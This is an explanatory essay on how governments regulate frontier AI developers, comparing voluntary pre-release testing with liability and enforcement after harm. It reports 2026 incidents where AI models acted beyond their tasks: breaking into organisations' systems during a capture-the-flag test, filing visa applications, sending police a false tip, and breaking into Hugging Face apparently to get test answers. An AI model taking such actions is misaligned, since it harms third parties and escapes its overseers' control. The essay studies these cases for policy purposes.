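# Voluntary preventive engagement and enforcement after harm in the regulation of frontier AI developers

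## Acting before or after harm, by agreement or by compulsion

A government that wants the companies behind the most capable AI systems to behave safely can work with a company before anything goes wrong, for instance by testing a new model that the company has agreed to hand over. Or it can wait until a system has hurt someone, and then investigate, sue or fine the company responsible. Regulators of factories, banks and medicines face the same choice, and much of the theory comes from those fields. For AI, the choice became a practical one in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, disclosed incidents in which their models had taken unintended actions on other organisations' systems and in some cases hacked them, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

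### The companies and the public bodies

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. This standard rises as the field advances, so a frontier model of 2024 may no longer qualify in 2026. Few companies can afford to build such systems. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the cost of one at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and counts five to ten American firms that build them.

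Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that the law should regulate these firms and their activities as a whole, instead of single models that cross some threshold of computing power. One of their reasons is that o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, could beat many frontier models at coding but would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold in a bill California had just considered. Another is that some of the danger comes from things like how a company guards its research secrets or whether it watches for sabotage by its own staff, which have little to do with the properties of any one model.

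The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI, so several bodies deal with developers under different powers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, tests models under agreements with their developers and cannot force a company to hand one over. It runs on $10 million a year, has no permanent head and no longer publishes its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a November 2026 report. Its official name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, following President Trump's instruction that agencies write "Super Intelligence" for "artificial intelligence". The Super Intelligence Force, a White House group that Trump set up in the autumn of 2026, has 120 days to recommend government action, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI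 to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can demand information from companies and act against deceptive or unfair business practices. The federal government can also use export controls to cut foreign users off from a model.

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers that each state's attorney general can enforce in court. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. It can demand documents and evaluate models itself, and the Commission can impose fines. American and European courts can order a company to pay for harm it has caused.

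### Two distinctions inside one contrast

Voluntary engagement means contact with a regulator that happens before harm and that the company may lawfully decline. Enforcement after harm means the investigations, lawsuits, penalties and orders that follow damage. The two differ both in when the state acts and in whether the company can refuse. If developers behaved better under voluntary engagement, the comparison alone would not show whether the early timing or the freedom to refuse was the reason.

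Pulling the two apart gives four combinations.

| | The company may decline | The law compels the company |
|---|---|---|
| Before harm | Voluntary engagement: CAISI tests an unreleased model under an agreement with its developer | Preventive duty: California's S.B. 53 obliges a developer to publish a safety framework |
| After harm | Disclosure and repair on offer: Anthropic contacts the organisations that its models broke into | Enforcement after harm: a court awards damages, which California's S.B. 1047 would have let the attorney general seek |

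CAISI's own announcement of its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in EIN Presswire's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, best describes testing by agreement. Developers let CAISI examine models before and after release. They often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can see what the models are capable of. Specialists from other agencies may join in, and some testing can take place in classified settings. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their older agreements. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that every major American frontier developer now takes part, though its count leaves out Meta.

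The developer decides what to do about a worrying test result. CAISI refers to "voluntary product improvements", and the announcement gives the agency no power to delay a release. Outsiders also have little information. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August 2026. A month later it had still not released the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026), from BBB National Programs, an American body that runs industry self-regulation schemes, usefully distinguishes review, in which the two sides exchange information and spot risks, from accountability, which needs standards, independent evaluation and some way of checking conduct against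 what the company promised. The distinction holds even though BBB National Programs has an interest in selling accountability.

A preventive duty is a legal obligation that applies before any harm occurs and that the state can enforce even if none follows. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary codes and finds the same four measures in nearly all of them: writing a safety framework, publishing it (often with redactions), assessing models' dangerous capabilities and taking steps to reduce the risk. The texts differ on other points, such as outside evaluation. Illinois's S.B. 315 requires developers to bring in outside evaluators, while California's S.B. 53 leaves that choice to developers and requires them only to disclose whether they did so. Outside testing of a model therefore falls in the table's right-hand column in Illinois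 and its left-hand column in California, because the table sorts acts by their legal footing, not by how useful or thorough they are.

The lower left of the table gets less attention, though 2026 provided many examples. In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Its staff had set the models a "capture the flag" exercise, a standard test in which the player must break into another machine on a network and retrieve hidden information. The models got into real organisations' systems by basic means such as weak passwords. Anthropic had contacted all three before it went public, according to PBS News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.

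In October Anthropic reported further incidents. One model had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public web form, and another had sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic notified each agency and restricted some kinds of internet access for its models. The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

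That complaint reflects the weakness of anything a company offers on its own terms, which is that the company also chooses the timing and contents. Greg Casar, a Texas congressman, had asked Anthropic about the earlier break-ins. He wrote back that its August 2026 answer did not address two of his questions: whether it would commit to guardrails that guarantee no recurrence, and whether it would keep pursuing self-improving AI before such guardrails exist. Anthropic faced no penalty for an incomplete reply because the questions came in a letter from one congressman.

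S.B. 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, shows how one statute can fill both right-hand cells, using compulsion before and after harm. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe two main parts. The first would have made developers submit safety plans. The second would have required them to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and let the attorney general seek damages if a developer's failure to take that care caused such a harm.

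### Cases that strain the table

California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty from a developer that never publishes the framework S.B. 53 calls for, even if its models never hurt anyone. This is enforcement, but it follows a breach of the rule rather than harm, so the penalty belongs with the preventive duty in the upper right, not in the bottom row. A regulator could therefore levy many fines in a year when no model injured anybody, and a count of fines would be a poor guide to how much harm there had been.

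Duties to report incidents belong partly in each of the two rows. New York's RAISE Act, for example, gives developers 72 hours to report. An incident triggers the duty, so people may already have been harmed, but the developer answers for failing to report. The duty is preventive mostly because the regulator or other companies might prevent the next incident if they hear about this one in time.

The distinction between agreement and compulsion is harder to apply when a company makes a promise while a ban is in force. On 12 June 2026 the federal government used export controls to block foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. OECD's *US Government Restricts Access to Anthropic's Advanced AI Models Over Security Concerns* (2026) classifies the event as a hazard rather than an incident because no harm had yet occurred (the site marks that classification as AI-generated, but the reasoning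 is sound). The order was therefore compulsion before harm. Suppose a developer in this position offers extra testing in the hope that the government will lift the ban. The offer is voluntary by the definition above, since the developer may lawfully decline to make it, but declining would leave it with a product it cannot sell abroad. It is sensible to record the ban as compulsory and the offer as voluntary, and to be cautious about attributing any later improvement to the offer. The word "voluntary" describes the company's legal position and is not evidence about why the company agreed.

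The reverse case is a demand that sounds compulsory but may not be. After Anthropic's October disclosure, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force said of incident reporting and repair, "This notification and remediation process is not optional." The demand covers all AI companies, but Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the statement did not make clear what would happen to a company that ignored it. Without a law behind it, the demand is a request, and compliance with it belongs in the left-hand column. There is some doubt about this, because the chair of the FTC helps to lead the Force and a company might well expect that agency to scrutinize anyone who refused. The demand would then be a threat, which can be effective, but it would still not be a legal duty.

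A developer can choose whether to promise that outside experts will test its models. Once it tells customers that they do, the statement has to be true, because the FTC can treat a deceptive claim about AI as a violation without any law specific to AI. BBB National Programs cites the agency's actions over unsubstantiated claims by DoNotPay and Air AI, neither of which is a frontier developer. A promise of outside testing is therefore voluntary preventive engagement, even though the duty to describe it truthfully falls under enforcement after harm.

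This protection is limited. A company that openly drops its promise has not deceived anyone about what it will do next, and a company that promises only to "take safety seriously" has said little that an investigator could prove false. Because the rule punishes false statements, it gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep promises vague. Voluntary standards can still gain legal weight in another way. BBB National Programs notes that courts and regulators often use them to judge what counts as reasonable conduct, so they may affect who pays after an accident.

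### Three meanings of "less enforcement"

A common argument for early cooperation is that it leads to less enforcement later, but this could happen for different reasons. Companies that cooperate might violate the rules less often, or the regulator might look at them less closely or forgive more of what it finds.

A little arithmetic helps. Let V be the number of violations in a year, d the share of them that the regulator detects, and s the share of detected violations that it punishes. The number of penalties is then

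E = V × d × s.

If there are 100 violations (V), and the regulator detects half of them (d) and punishes 40 per cent of those it detects (s), it imposes 20 penalties. An engagement programme that halves any one of these three quantities cuts the penalties to 10, so someone who sees only the penalties cannot tell which quantity fell. The public can eventually tell whether violations have fallen, because 50 remain if V has halved, but all 100 remain if d or s has.

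The outcome may be worse than that, because V will tend to rise if companies respond at all to a lower expected fine. The chance that a given violation ends in a penalty is d × s, which starts at 20 per cent and falls to 10 per cent if either factor is halved. With a fine of $1 million, the expected fine per violation then falls from $200,000 to $100,000.

So only the fall in violations is a safety gain in itself. The other two can still be good policy. An inspector who spends less time on a careful company has more for a careless one, and companies may tell a forgiving regulator about problems it would never have found. But in both cases the safety benefit is fewer violations elsewhere or later, which requires separate evidence. Even V depends on how well the rules reflect safety, since it counts a framework published a week late the same as a dangerous release.

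The middle term, d, is especially hard to interpret for frontier AI. One of the visa applications that Anthropic reported in October dated from May. When detection depends this heavily on the developer's own searches and candour, an absence of penalties is weak evidence of good behaviour. The last term is just as hard to interpret. The White House told Anthropic to disclose and repair but named no penalty. Officials may have been lenient, or they may have had no rule to apply.

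Engagement can also increase the number of penalties even as violations fall. An agency that examines unreleased models with the safeguards off, and passes what it learns to an enforcer, will probably notice violations that an outsider would miss. Suppose violations fall from 100 to 80, detection rises from a half to three quarters, and the enforcer still penalises 40 per cent of detected violations. Penalties then rise from 20 to 24.

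## When the prospect of paying for harm is enough

People who fell a tree in their garden usually take care to miss the neighbour's roof because they would have to pay for the damage, even though no agency inspects them. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, use tree-felling as an example of a risk that the threat of a lawsuit controls more cheaply than permits would. Their opposite example is air pollution, because writing a rule for a factory costs less than having everyone downwind sue it. If building a frontier model is like felling a tree in this respect, governments have little need to deal with developers before harm occurs, by agreement or otherwise.

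### The deterrence condition

The case for relying on liability borrows its logic from the economist Gary Becker, whose 1968 essay *Crime and Punishment* described an offender as someone who weighs the gain from an offence against the probability and size of the punishment. A company deciding on a precaution can make the same calculation. Suppose the precaution costs c and would remove a risk entirely. Let p be the chance that the harm happens without it, q the chance that the company then has to pay, and D the amount. The company takes the precaution if

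p × q × D > c.

Society bears the whole harm, H, whether or not anyone sues, so a precaution is worth taking if p × H > c. This test agrees with the company's own test for every possible precaution only if q × D = H. The company will then take each precaution that is worth its cost, and the state does not need to know p or c. If victims win only a quarter of the time, a court can in principle make q × D equal H by awarding four times the harm.

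This argument holds only if the company has a fair idea of p and of what the precaution achieves. Victims must also be able to identify the company, sue it and win, and the company must be able to pay. The damages must match the harm, which is doubtful when people die. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* models situations in which victims get only partial compensation and can affect their own exposure to the risk. In these situations, negligence liability alone gives poor results, and the best policy may add safety rules.

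The people who decide on precautions must also care about a payment that may be years away. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) recalls telling a Senate hearing in 2023 that litigation can take a decade or more. A company that discounts the future at 10 per cent a year values a $1 billion payment ten years away at about $390 million today, unless the court adds interest.

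The premises hold fairly well for much of the ordinary damage AI products cause. When a coding assistant deletes a customer's files, the customer knows who supplied it, the supplier can afford the loss, and unhappy customers can go elsewhere. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), an analysis of how insurers affect safety, finds that market forces generally reinforce liability in this way for small risks and product accidents.

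Contracts can weaken the deterrent effect of having to pay for harm. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one large provider's commercial terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. A stranger whose computers an AI system breaks into has not signed such a contract, but also isn't a customer who can take their business elsewhere.

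### Shavell's four considerations

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) gives four considerations for choosing between liability and rules set in advance: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might avoid being sued, and what each system costs to run. Liability works better if companies know more than the regulator, because it leaves the choice of precautions to them. It works less well than regulation if companies could not pay for the harm or might never be sued. Liability also tends to cost less to run, since courts act only after an accident, while an inspectorate must be funded every year.

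A frontier developer knows much more about its models than any agency does. It ran the training, holds the logs, and knows how much money and time each safeguard would take. But the law professor Gabriel Weil points out in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* that even developers cannot verify whether a model is aligned, meaning whether it pursues the goals they intended. A company that estimates p at a tenth of its true value will skip worthwhile precautions even if the courts work perfectly.

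The developer's private knowledge also causes problems at trial, because the developer holds the evidence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers' secrecy about testing and safety practices makes it hard to establish liability when harm occurs. So the developer's private knowledge is a reason to leave safety decisions to the developer, but it also lowers q.

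Developers have a real chance of escaping suit when the harm comes from AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own by using software tools. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not identify the model behind them. That was settled only when OpenAI admitted its models were responsible.

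Tracing harm to its source gets harder when AI agents delegate to other agents. *Multi-Agent AI is Outpacing the Liability Frameworks Built for Single-Agent Systems* (Srinivasan, 2026) describes a task that one company's agent hands to a second company's agent, which calls on a third company's, without any human choosing the combination. The harm may come from the way the three interact, even if none would have caused it alone. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it does not settle which of the three companies should pay. Srinivasan wants lawmakers to require infrastructure that makes such chains traceable, which would be a preventive duty meant to make liability work.

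Records would help less with open models. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* notes that thousands of developers may have copied and modified such a model, so victims may find no clear owner to sue.

Liability is usually cheaper to run than regulation because a regulator would have to watch thousands of drivers or shopkeepers. But there are so few frontier developers that an agency can watch them all fairly cheaply, while one trial over how a company trained a model could occupy expert witnesses for years. Waiting for harm therefore probably saves little on running costs here, though a badly designed rule can cost far more in delayed products than in inspectors' salaries.

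Shavell concluded that the typical tort calls mainly for liability, while activities with significant hazards to health or the environment also call for direct constraints. Frontier AI produces harms of both kinds. Liability is well suited to harms such as deleted files, but much less suited to a disaster that would bankrupt the developer.

### Harm larger than the company

Suppose a planned training run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1,000 billion of damage, and a $0.4 billion precaution would remove the risk. The developer has assets of $100 billion, and the victims would certainly sue and win.

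The precaution prevents 0.001 × $1,000 billion = $1 billion of expected harm, which is more than twice its cost. But the company cannot lose more than the $100 billion it has, so the precaution saves it only 0.001 × $100 billion = $0.1 billion. The company declines because this is less than the precaution costs.

Economists call such a company judgment-proof because it could not pay the full damages. Liability therefore does not fully deter it. The company would lose the same amount in a $100 billion accident as in one ten times worse, so it has no financial reason to work on preventing the worse one in particular. This precaution would pay for itself only if the company stood to lose more than $400 billion.

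The example leaves out that managers may dread a catastrophe for reasons other than money, which could make the company more careful. It also leaves out distortions that Trout says would make the company even less careful, including overconfident founders, the hope of a government bailout, and a race for market share in which a cautious developer could fall behind.

### Strict liability, insurance and damages for near misses

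Under negligence, the usual rule for accidents, the victim must show that the company took less than reasonable care. Under strict liability, the company pays however careful it was. American courts already apply strict liability to blasting, crop dusting and keeping wild animals, which are dangerous even when done carefully. Weil thinks it should also apply to frontier AI development, because OpenAI's precautions before the Hugging Face break-in were not obviously careless and still failed. He would not apply the rule to all software. Vox's *Can the courts save us from dangerous AI?*, which described his original proposal in 2024, gives a chess program as an example of what he would exempt.

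Strict liability does the most good when the company can pay but fault is hard to prove. Suppose a company could spend $40 million on a precaution that would prevent a 5 per cent chance of $2 billion in damage, an expected harm of $100 million. If victims can prove fault in only 30 per cent of cases, the company expects to pay $30 million and skips the precaution. If it must pay regardless of fault, it expects to pay the full $100 million and takes the precaution.

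The rule also covers accidents during internal testing. Weil notes that most AI regulation does not cover these because it applies only once a system is deployed externally. In the $1,000 billion example, however, strict liability changes nothing because the company was already certain to lose in court.

The legal route to strict liability matters too. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in policy analyst Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, explains that influential guidance for American judges changed in 1998 to favor judging a product's design by weighing risk against utility, which is closer to negligence. A victim who relied on product law would then have to argue about what the developer should have done. Weil's comparison with blasting and wild animals avoids that argument.

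Compulsory insurance deals more directly with the company's lack of money to pay for the harm. If an insurer covered the whole $1,000 billion, a fair premium would be $1 billion without the precaution and close to nothing with it, so the company would spend $0.4 billion on the precaution. Partial cover can also be enough. If the company still had its own $100 billion at stake, it would take the precaution once it had to buy more than $300 billion of cover.

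The effect of insurance depends on whether the insurer can see what the company does. If the premium is the same with or without the precaution, full cover removes even the $0.1 billion incentive to take care that the company had before. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss.

Trout prefers a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, that would cover a few large developers for the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. The insurance mandate would bar pure captives, insurers owned by the company they insure, because they would leave the risk with that company. Trout does not expect such a specialised insurer to appear unless the government intervenes. Trout acknowledges critics' evidence that insurers have underpriced risks to win customers and encouraged clients to hide information. Trout works for an AI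 insurance company, which did not finance the research.

Nuclear power offers a mixed precedent for insuring disasters. Kierans and colleagues explain that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps American liability for nuclear accidents at the most insurance the industry can get. Victims would receive money quickly, but the cap does not limit the damage itself. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that panellists at a Congressional Internet Caucus event discussed a scheme for AI based on the Act. A cap makes it possible to insure developers, but it also recreates the problem in the worked example at a higher figure, because the developer pays nothing for damage above the cap.

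Weil suggests that courts address uninsurable risks by awarding punitive damages after smaller accidents, while the company can still pay. The Hugging Face break-in did limited harm, but a similar escape might have hit critical infrastructure. The award would reflect the uninsurable risk the developer had imposed on others as well as the actual damage.

In the worked example, without insurance, the company ignores $0.9 billion of the $1 billion in expected harm. Suppose the same training run also has a 2 per cent chance of a near miss, which the precaution would prevent too. Punitive damages of $45 billion for each near miss would make up the missing $0.9 billion (0.02 × $45 billion), and the company could pay them. If the chance of a near miss were only 0.5 per cent, the award would have to be $180 billion, more than the company owns. Near misses must be at least nine times as likely as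 the catastrophe to restore the full incentive, so the scheme fails for disasters that come without warning.

The court would also have to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened, and an estimate ten times too high would make the award ten times too large. Weil himself concedes that the risk in the Hugging Face case may have been small, because the models seem to have acted only to get the answers to their test. A more serious problem is that, when outsiders cannot trace an incident, a developer that expects to pay $45 billion for a near miss has a strong reason to keep quiet about it.

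### When nobody knows the standard of care

A company that can pay every claim may still take too little care if it cannot tell what a court will count as reasonable. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) make this argument in the published version of the paper with the tree-felling example.

Let x be the company's spending on care. Under negligence it pays for an accident only if x falls short of the standard that the court announces afterwards. Write A(x) for the expected cost of accidents, which falls as care rises, and R(x) for the chance that the court's standard turns out to be higher than x. The company chooses x to minimise

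x + A(x) × R(x),

whereas the best choice for society minimises x + A(x).

An extra million dollars of care benefits the company in two ways. It reduces accident costs, though the company weights that saving by R, the probability that it would have to pay. It also improves the company's chance of passing the court's test, which benefits the company but not society. The company therefore has a reason to take less care than is best, because it discounts the accident savings, and a reason to take more, because it wants to pass the test.

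Suppose the company already spends the best amount on care for society, so another $1 million would prevent $1 million in accident costs. Expected accident costs are $10 million, and the company thinks it has an even chance of failing the test, so it expects to keep only $0.5 million of that saving. If the standard is vague, the extra care might cut the chance of failure by 2 percentage points, which is worth another $0.2 million. The company then gets back $0.7 million of the $1 million, so it spends less than it should. If the standard is clear, the same spending might cut the chance of failure by 20 points, which is worth $2 million. That brings the company's return to $2.5 million, so it spends too much.

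The 1987 version used genetic engineering as its example of a new technology with a vague standard, and car accidents as its familiar case. Frontier AI is closer to genetic engineering. Weil notes that a plaintiff would first have to establish what counts as reasonable care in training, evaluating and containing a frontier model.

A legal minimum can correct the shortfall. Kolstad and colleagues assume that courts may set a standard above the minimum but not below it. Suppose the minimum rules out the lowest 30 per cent of the standards the company had thought possible. Each remaining standard becomes 1/0.7 times as likely, which raises the company's return on $1 million of care from $0.7 million to $1 million and keeps the company at the best level of care.

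The minimum that does this is lower than the best level of care, because 30 per cent of the possible standards lie below it, compared with 50 per cent below the best level. Kolstad and colleagues show that, in general, a regulator should require less care than is best for society when liability also applies. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, later completed the argument by adding a mild premise.

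Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, had already found a case for using both liability and regulation, but for different reasons. In his model, liability is too weak because some companies that cause harm are never sued or cannot pay, and regulation is too crude because the regulator cannot tell which companies are more dangerous. A common minimum standard makes the less dangerous companies take some care, and the threat of being sued leads the more dangerous ones to take more care than the minimum requires.

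Kolstad and colleagues' result supports a modest preventive duty for the middling harms of frontier AI. Voluntary standards, which courts often consult already, might partly serve the same purpose. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case in which the court ruled against a tugboat for lacking a working radio receiver, even though going without one was common practice. A court could similarly judge a developer by the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards institute, even if all the developer's rivals ignored the framework.

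The model does not justify a low minimum for catastrophes, however, because it leaves out bankruptcy. If no lawsuit could succeed, the regulator should demand the full level of care that society wants. Kolstad and colleagues think this might apply to harms that are new, poorly understood and possibly catastrophic.

### The 2026 dispute over liability law

The Trump administration favors liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety comes from making creators "liable for what they build and generate". *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability laws work better than new rules. They prefer liability to regulation and believe that present law supplies enough of it. Weil shares their preference but thinks present law does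 not supply enough liability.

Weil explains the gap by imagining that a human employee of OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise. OpenAI would be liable even if it had hired and supervised the employee carefully, because employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit in their work. An AI agent is not an employee, and it has no legal duties to breach. The main federal hacking statute covers people who "intentionally" enter a computer without permission, which is hard to apply when no human intended the intrusion. Hugging Face would therefore have to prove that OpenAI or its staff were negligent, and Weil doubts that it could.

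Treating agents like employees would close only part of this gap. A nightclub is liable for a bouncer who is too rough at the door, but not for one who leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. By the same logic, Weil says, a developer would be liable for an agent that broke the law while doing its assigned task, as OpenAI's did, but probably not for one pursuing a goal of its own that it picked up in training. The rule would therefore not cover the failure that worries many safety researchers most, which is a good reason to prefer strict liability to the employment analogy.

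Other lawyers think courts can extend existing doctrine further. Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* summarises a paper in which Daniel Gervais and John Nay argue that courts have never needed to look inside a mind to find intent, because they infer it from conduct and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay propose five factors for deciding whether to treat an agent's conduct as intentional, including how far the agent went beyond its instructions and how persistently it pursued a goal. As Mondaq notes, these factors are not yet a recognised legal test, and no court has to use them.

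Aaron Rieke, a former FTC official, said at the event Keith covered that negligence and product liability already give plaintiffs a starting point for claims over a company's own conduct. The other panellists' doubts were about harder cases, such as an open model that several parties had modified.

Judges will decide who is right, and Stanciuc reports that lawsuits are already testing the question. But deterrence depends on what companies expect now. A developer that sees a 30 per cent chance of losing in court will factor in only 30 per cent of the damages, even if judges later agree with Gervais and Nay. This uncertainty weakens the administration's case for relying on existing law.

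Legislators have proposed to remove some of it:

- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill in October 2026 that would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. That keeps fault in the test, and with it the argument over what is reasonable.
- Representative Lori Trahan's draft would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care.
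- Bills in Rhode Island and New York apply when an AI system does something that would be a tort for a human. If neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended the conduct or was negligent, the developer pays regardless of its care.

All of these are new rules, so the administration's two options, liability and legislation, partly overlap. The EU has moved the other way on liability. It abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note, but kept the AI Act's preventive duties.

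Marcus has a more basic objection to the administration's reasoning. He wants AI companies to pay for the damage they cause, but denies that this is an argument against regulating them, since commercial aviation is subject to both liability and regulation. Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official whom he quotes, adds the examples of cars, drugs and financial services, where government standards, verification and incident investigation operate alongside liability. These examples show that liability and regulation can coexist, but not how much safety each adds. The theory of Shavell and of Kolstad and colleagues is better support on that question.

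When Hawley questioned Marcus at the 2023 hearing, he said that companies usually end up controlling the agencies that oversee them, so Congress should simply let people sue. This is a serious point, because a company that has won over a regulator still has to face every plaintiff. But lawsuits do not help when nobody can trace the harm or the company cannot pay for it. Marcus says that Hawley now supports both liability and regulation.

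Ball worries that tort law will deter too much and could bring the AI industry's progress to a dramatic halt. In the Hyperdimensional essay, he observes that vaccines, rocket launches and internet services all grew up with some protection from lawsuits, and that software has mostly escaped liability because its makers disclaim it by contract and nobody can say what careful programming requires. Too much deterrence is possible under the deterrence condition, because a developer that pays for all the harm its models do but captures only part of their benefit may hold back a model that would be good for society. But Ball's examples give less support to the case for leaving AI alone, because vaccines and rocket launches both need government approval first.

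In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes letting developers opt in to oversight by private bodies that the government authorises. A developer that met a heightened standard of care would be protected from tort suits over its customers' misuse of its models. Under those terms, it could still be sued if its own agents broke into somebody's systems during a test, since no customer would be involved.

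The bargain also depends on the answer to Weil's question about present law. If plaintiffs can rarely win against a developer, few developers would accept extra oversight in exchange for protection from lawsuits.

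## Why a developer would cooperate before it is made to

Ball's proposal would reward a developer for accepting oversight by protecting it from some lawsuits. Developers have other reasons to cooperate, and nearly all the large American ones already let the government test their models. Their reasons affect what oversight they will agree to. A company that wants to find the flaws in its model can benefit from a tough examiner, whereas a company that mainly wants to look responsible would be better off with an easy one.

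### What a company gains by agreeing

Many voluntary agreements exist because companies wanted to avoid a tax or stricter regulation. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) describes agreements that German energy companies made under threat of a carbon tax and that Norwegian companies made under threat of a packaging tax. *A Framework for Analyzing Environmental Voluntary Agreements* (Delmas and Terlaak, 2017) lists a lighter regulatory burden among the benefits firms can get from such agreements. A frontier developer could hope that visible cooperation will persuade Congress to pass a milder law, or none at all.

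Government testers may also know things that the developer does not. The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 requires agencies to develop a classified test of how well models can hack (Mondaq, 2026). A company without access to secret intelligence about foreign hackers would struggle to write such a test. Finding a dangerous ability before release is usually cheaper than finding it afterward, so a developer could want this help even if no law were in prospect. But if the developer releases a model despite a government warning and someone is hurt, the victim's lawyers can try to use the warning as evidence of carelessness. A company that worries more about lawsuits than about the flaw might therefore prefer not to be told about it.

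Reputation is another motive. Delmas and Terlaak note that firms use environmental agreements to show customers that they behave responsibly. A bank choosing between two AI models may similarly prefer the one that outsiders have examined, since it can't easily examine either itself. Reputation motivates the developer only if the bank can see what the developer promised and whether it kept the promise. And because customers reward the appearance of safety, a developer will prefer the less expensive of two promises that impress them equally.

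The government is a customer as well as a regulator. The June order tells the Department of Homeland Security to help federal agencies, local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. Developers that take part in the order's testing scheme can help choose the "trusted partners" that receive a model early. Mondaq expects a developer that refuses to take part to risk national-security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* cites the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as a sign that the government is ready to apply pressure. This does not prove that any developer joined to win a contract. One that did would have most reason to offer what the customer cares about, and a security agency may care more about hacking than about other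 dangers.

Companies that take part early can also influence later rules. At the time of the June order, OpenAI published a strategy paper calling for a binding national framework in which CAISI would have to test the most powerful models before release. The Decoder attributes this both to concern about safety and to business interests, because compulsory testing would favour large, well-funded companies and could keep cheap Chinese models out of the American market. This motive differs from the others because a company that expects a law to hurt its rivals more than itself may want the law to pass, so the prospect of legislation does not threaten it.

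### How much cooperation a threat can buy

Economists have worked out the first of these motives in most detail. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled a polluter that can either make an agreement with the regulator or take its chances with the legislature. Their central idea needs only a little arithmetic. Let L be the cost of the law to the company, and p the chance that the law passes if the company refuses to cooperate. If joining a voluntary programme removes the threat, the company will accept any programme whose cost v satisfies

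v ≤ p × L.

Suppose the law would cost the company $100 million and has a 50 per cent chance of passing. Refusing a voluntary programme then has an expected cost of $50 million, so the company will accept one that costs up to that much.

The regulator has a reason to settle too. If it waits for the legislature, it has a 50% chance of getting the law's full protection and otherwise gets nothing. Suppose the company, if free to choose its own methods, could provide the same protection for $80 million, or half of it for $40 million. A programme costing between $40 million and $50 million would then give the public more protection than it could expect from waiting, and cost the company less than it would otherwise expect to pay. Segerson and Miceli show that when there is only one company, a deal that benefits both sides always exists.

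A company will commit to less when a law is less likely. If the chance of a law falls to 10 per cent, the company will pay at most $10 million, and a regulator with no better option should accept anything worth more than $8 million. At 80 per cent, the company would pay up to $80 million, which is enough for all the protection that the law would have required. Segerson and Miceli likewise find that a more likely law generally produces a stronger agreement. If the law is likely enough, the agreement can reach the level that is best for society, but this is not guaranteed, and a company that bargains well may give up much less than the maximum.

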